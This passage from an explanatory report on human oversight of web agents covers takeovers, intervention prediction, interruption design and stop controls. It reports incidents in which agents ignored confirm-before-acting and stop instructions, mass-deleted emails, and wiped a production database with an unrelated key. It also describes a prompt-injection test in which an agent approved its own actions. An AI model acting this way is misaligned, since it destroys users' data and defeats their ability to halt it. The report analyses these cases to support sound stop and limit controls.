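| None | 30.3% | – |
| More capable model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model with extra information | 51.9% | 10% |

Mid-task help can't explain all of these gains, which look large for so few requests. The simulated users also commented on the plan before the agent started, and they supplied a final answer if the agent gave none. With the better-informed user, this happened on 18% of questions, and the human-written plan often contained the answer. Much of the 21.6-point gain could have come from the simulated user answering the question itself.

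Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human help, because real users can step in whenever they like. But they can also be away from the screen, misunderstand the page or give bad advice, so the estimate could just as well be too high.

In their user study, described earlier, twelve people ran the pizza, tuna and aquarium tasks at once. Participants gave the system a good usability score, 74.58 out of 100, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. Most took over because the agent was slow or seemed to be making a mistake. One took over out of curiosity, to look up something related to the task. Two ran into CAPTCHAs they couldn't pass even after taking over. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how often a takeover led to a better result.

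### Passwords, payments and sensitive sites

Some handovers are necessary even when the agent is working perfectly, because users may not want it to see a password or card number. OpenAI's Operator let users take direct control of the browser. Feng and colleagues describe a "watch mode" in Operator and the related ChatGPT agent, as of 2025. On sensitive sites, such as banks and email, the agent worked only under the user's direct supervision and stopped taking its regular screenshots.

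Magentic-UI protects users mainly by isolating the agent. The agent's browser is separate from the user's own, so it starts without saved passwords or logged-in accounts. However, the agent's screenshots and anything the user enters on a website go to the company that provides the language model. A user who types a card number into the shared browser may therefore disclose it to that company, even though the agent never requested it.

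Switching off screenshots protects the card number but makes it harder for the agent to take back control. If the employee also changes the seat while screenshots are off, the agent won't know. It needs to check the booking again once the payment details are no longer on the screen.

Watch mode can also fail when the user is present but not paying attention. Feng and colleagues compare it to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but can't ensure that they watch the road. Watch mode also interrupts the user's work if it comes on too often.

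People disagree about how much personal information to keep from an agent. In the Magentic-UI study, two participants liked the idea of the system knowing their passwords, while two wanted full control over sensitive data. Another wasn't comfortable sharing even a zip code, but thought that relatives who keep forgetting their passwords would want the agent to enter them.

### When and why people step in

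Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a flight from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. The participants used CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each action before the agent takes it. They could pause the agent or take over at any time.

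On the shared tasks, the agent took 7.1 steps on average and the user 1.6. The user's part lasted about 24 of the 117 seconds. On the tasks people chose themselves, they took only 0.9 steps. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which doesn't fit these averages. They imply about 500.)

Some people stepped in because the agent had made an error or was repeating an action that didn't work. Others did so because it had ignored a preference, such as shoes under $100. Often they hadn't stated the preference because they didn't think of it until they saw the agent make a choice, such as a brand of toothpaste. People also took over drop-down menus and CAPTCHAs, which the agent handled badly, and sometimes stopped it before a step they might not be able to undo.

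Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by when, how often and how much they stepped in, and by whether the agent acted again afterwards.

| Group | When they stepped in | What usually happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent finished the task |
| Takeover | Rarely, and late | The user finished the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | User and agent took turns |
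| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The user handed control back |

The researchers set the number of groups at four, and all the participants were between 20 and 30 and familiar with AI agents, so a different sample might fall into different groups. It's unclear why the "takeover" users kept control. They may have preferred to finish the job themselves, or explaining the change to the agent may have seemed like more work than making the last two clicks.

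### Predicting when the user will step in

If an agent could predict when the user would step in, it could pause at those moments and let the user ignore the rest. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction before each action. Users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps in their test set. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Predictor | Interventions predicted, out of 37 | False alarms |
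|---|---|---|
| Always predicts one | 37 | 214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on the recordings | 8 | 8 |
| Never predicts one | 0 | 0 |

The trained Gemma model raised far fewer false alarms than the commercial models, but it missed 29 of the 37 interventions. It was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a program that never predicts an intervention. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4–63.4% is in percentage points and is measured against two untrained models that did much worse than that program. On a score that rewards good timing, the trained Gemma model scored only slightly higher than Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.303 against 0.293.

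Even a perfect predictor of when users step in would miss some cases where they should, because it learns only from when they did. If nobody noticed that an agent had guessed a price, the model learns from the recording that guessing a price needs no interruption. An agent trained this way could fail to alert users to the mistakes they are worst at catching.

Guo and colleagues added their predictor to CowPilot and called the result PlowPilot. Sixteen people tried it, four from the original group and twelve new ones, and their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the original group's ratings of CowPilot. They agreed more strongly that they had finished faster than they would have alone (5.25 out of 7, up from 4.05). This suggests that people prefer fewer interruptions. But the two groups were mostly different people, and the ratings don't show whether PlowPilot's users missed more mistakes.

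### Reaching a user who is busy

A well-timed request still fails if the user is writing a report and doesn't see it. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, propose designing agents for people who give a task a few seconds of attention at a time. A user might delegate a goal in words, adjust something with a button, or just check how things are going. All of these draw on one stored record of the task:

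task = (goal, constraints, current state, available actions, history)

This record would also suit a handover. It can brief the user on the current state and available actions, and the agent can save the user's changes as new constraints. If the program can't establish the current state, Jin and colleagues want the display to show that uncertainty. They also want a button to keep its meaning between visits, so that someone who returns after an hour doesn't press it and get a different result.

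The Orvlet prototype shows each running task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds without activity. If the agent needs information, its question appears at the edge without moving the cursor out of the user's document, and stays there until the user reads or dismisses it.

Jin and colleagues report no user study, and their examples are playing music, showing clocks and looking up share prices. A quiet question works well for choosing a playlist, but much less well when a shuttle seat will be released in two minutes. Jin and colleagues suggest matching the strength of the signal to how serious a delay would be, but this gets harder when several agents need attention. Grouping their questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent one. A reasonable compromise is to group questions that can wait and interrupt the user immediately for a deadline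 or an irreversible step.

### Stopping as a separate requirement

Everything so far assumes that the agent halts when the user tells it to. The inbox incident mentioned earlier shows what can happen when it doesn't. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had told the open-source agent OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", and it ignored the instruction. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks before she gave it her real one.

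Yue had told the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and, as Huang quotes her, "don't take action until I tell you to." According to her explanation in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which a program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. She saw the deletions begin and sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued. In a post quoted by both The Daily Star and PC Gamer, she said she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent and end the program.

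Accounts of the damage differ. Wang and colleagues report that more than 200 emails were irreversibly deleted, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports hundreds. The AI Incident Database reports only that the agent "tried to delete" emails. The details seem to come mainly from Yue's posts.

Yue noticed and understood the problem, but stopping the agent took too long. A stop command sent as a chat message works only if the agent reads and acts on it. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second and reads new messages only after each batch of 100. A message that arrives just after a batch starts has no effect for 50 seconds. Even then, the model might misread it or keep deleting emails.

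A stop control has to work without the model's cooperation. The surrounding program should block further actions, clear the queue and cut off the agent's access to the account. The control should work from any device on which the user can give the agent instructions, and it should confirm that the agent has stopped. The agent must also have no access to the control. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off Magentic-UI's safeguards for a test, hidden instructions on a web page got the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. With the safeguards on, none of their 24 attack scenarios succeeded.

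A control that cuts off the agent's access shouldn't replace the pause button, because using it in the middle of a seat exchange could leave the employee without a booking. "Pause" can let the agent reach a safe point, while "Stop now" should take effect immediately and then list anything left half done.

### Controls between full delegation and shutdown

Yue's only effective option was to shut the agent down completely. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in other cases when they classified 695 publicly reported incidents, including some involving chatbots and voice assistants. In 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the system or take over and failed. In 60, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to prevent its effect, and in 54 of those the system was working largely on its own. These counts depend on what journalists and others chose to report, so they don't show how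 common such failures are.

When a product's own controls failed, people often had to stop it by other means. A man in Germany couldn't use his phone to silence an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music at 2 a.m., and the music stopped only when police entered his flat and unplugged the speaker. At an Australian telecoms company, a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and halting it wouldn't have called back the technicians already on the road.

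An agent can do damage before a user has time to press a stop button. One coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access key issued for managing web domains. The user needed the key's permissions to be limited before the agent started.

Wang and colleagues conclude that users need ways to limit an agent beforehand, stop it partway and undo what it has done, but that products mostly offer a choice between letting it run and switching it off. An intermediate control for an inbox could let the agent read and sort emails but not delete them. Another could pause it after 20 deletions until the user had checked them. If the program had enforced either limit on Yue's agent, losing her instruction would have done far less harm.

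### What a rule could require

Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should be able to require companies to offer some of these controls. They point out that several countries already require a one-click unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Their list of features to regulate includes interruption and takeover, watch mode, visible actions, and rules that users can set. Many products already have some of these features because customers like them, but a legal requirement would prevent companies from removing them later for convenience or under market pressure.

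They advise regulators to start with the features companies have the least reason to build, such as a display showing whether an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment it runs in, is still secure. A stop control that works at awkward moments is probably another such feature. A pause button looks good in a demonstration, but customers can't easily see whether it also cancels queued actions.

A rule that required only a visible button would therefore achieve little. Feng and colleagues want government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check that required features behave as expected. To test stopping, an evaluator could press the button at random moments, on both a phone and a computer, and measure how long the agent keeps acting. To test takeover, the evaluator could change a seat and a pick-up stop, hand control back without mentioning either change, and check whether both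 appear in the final booking.
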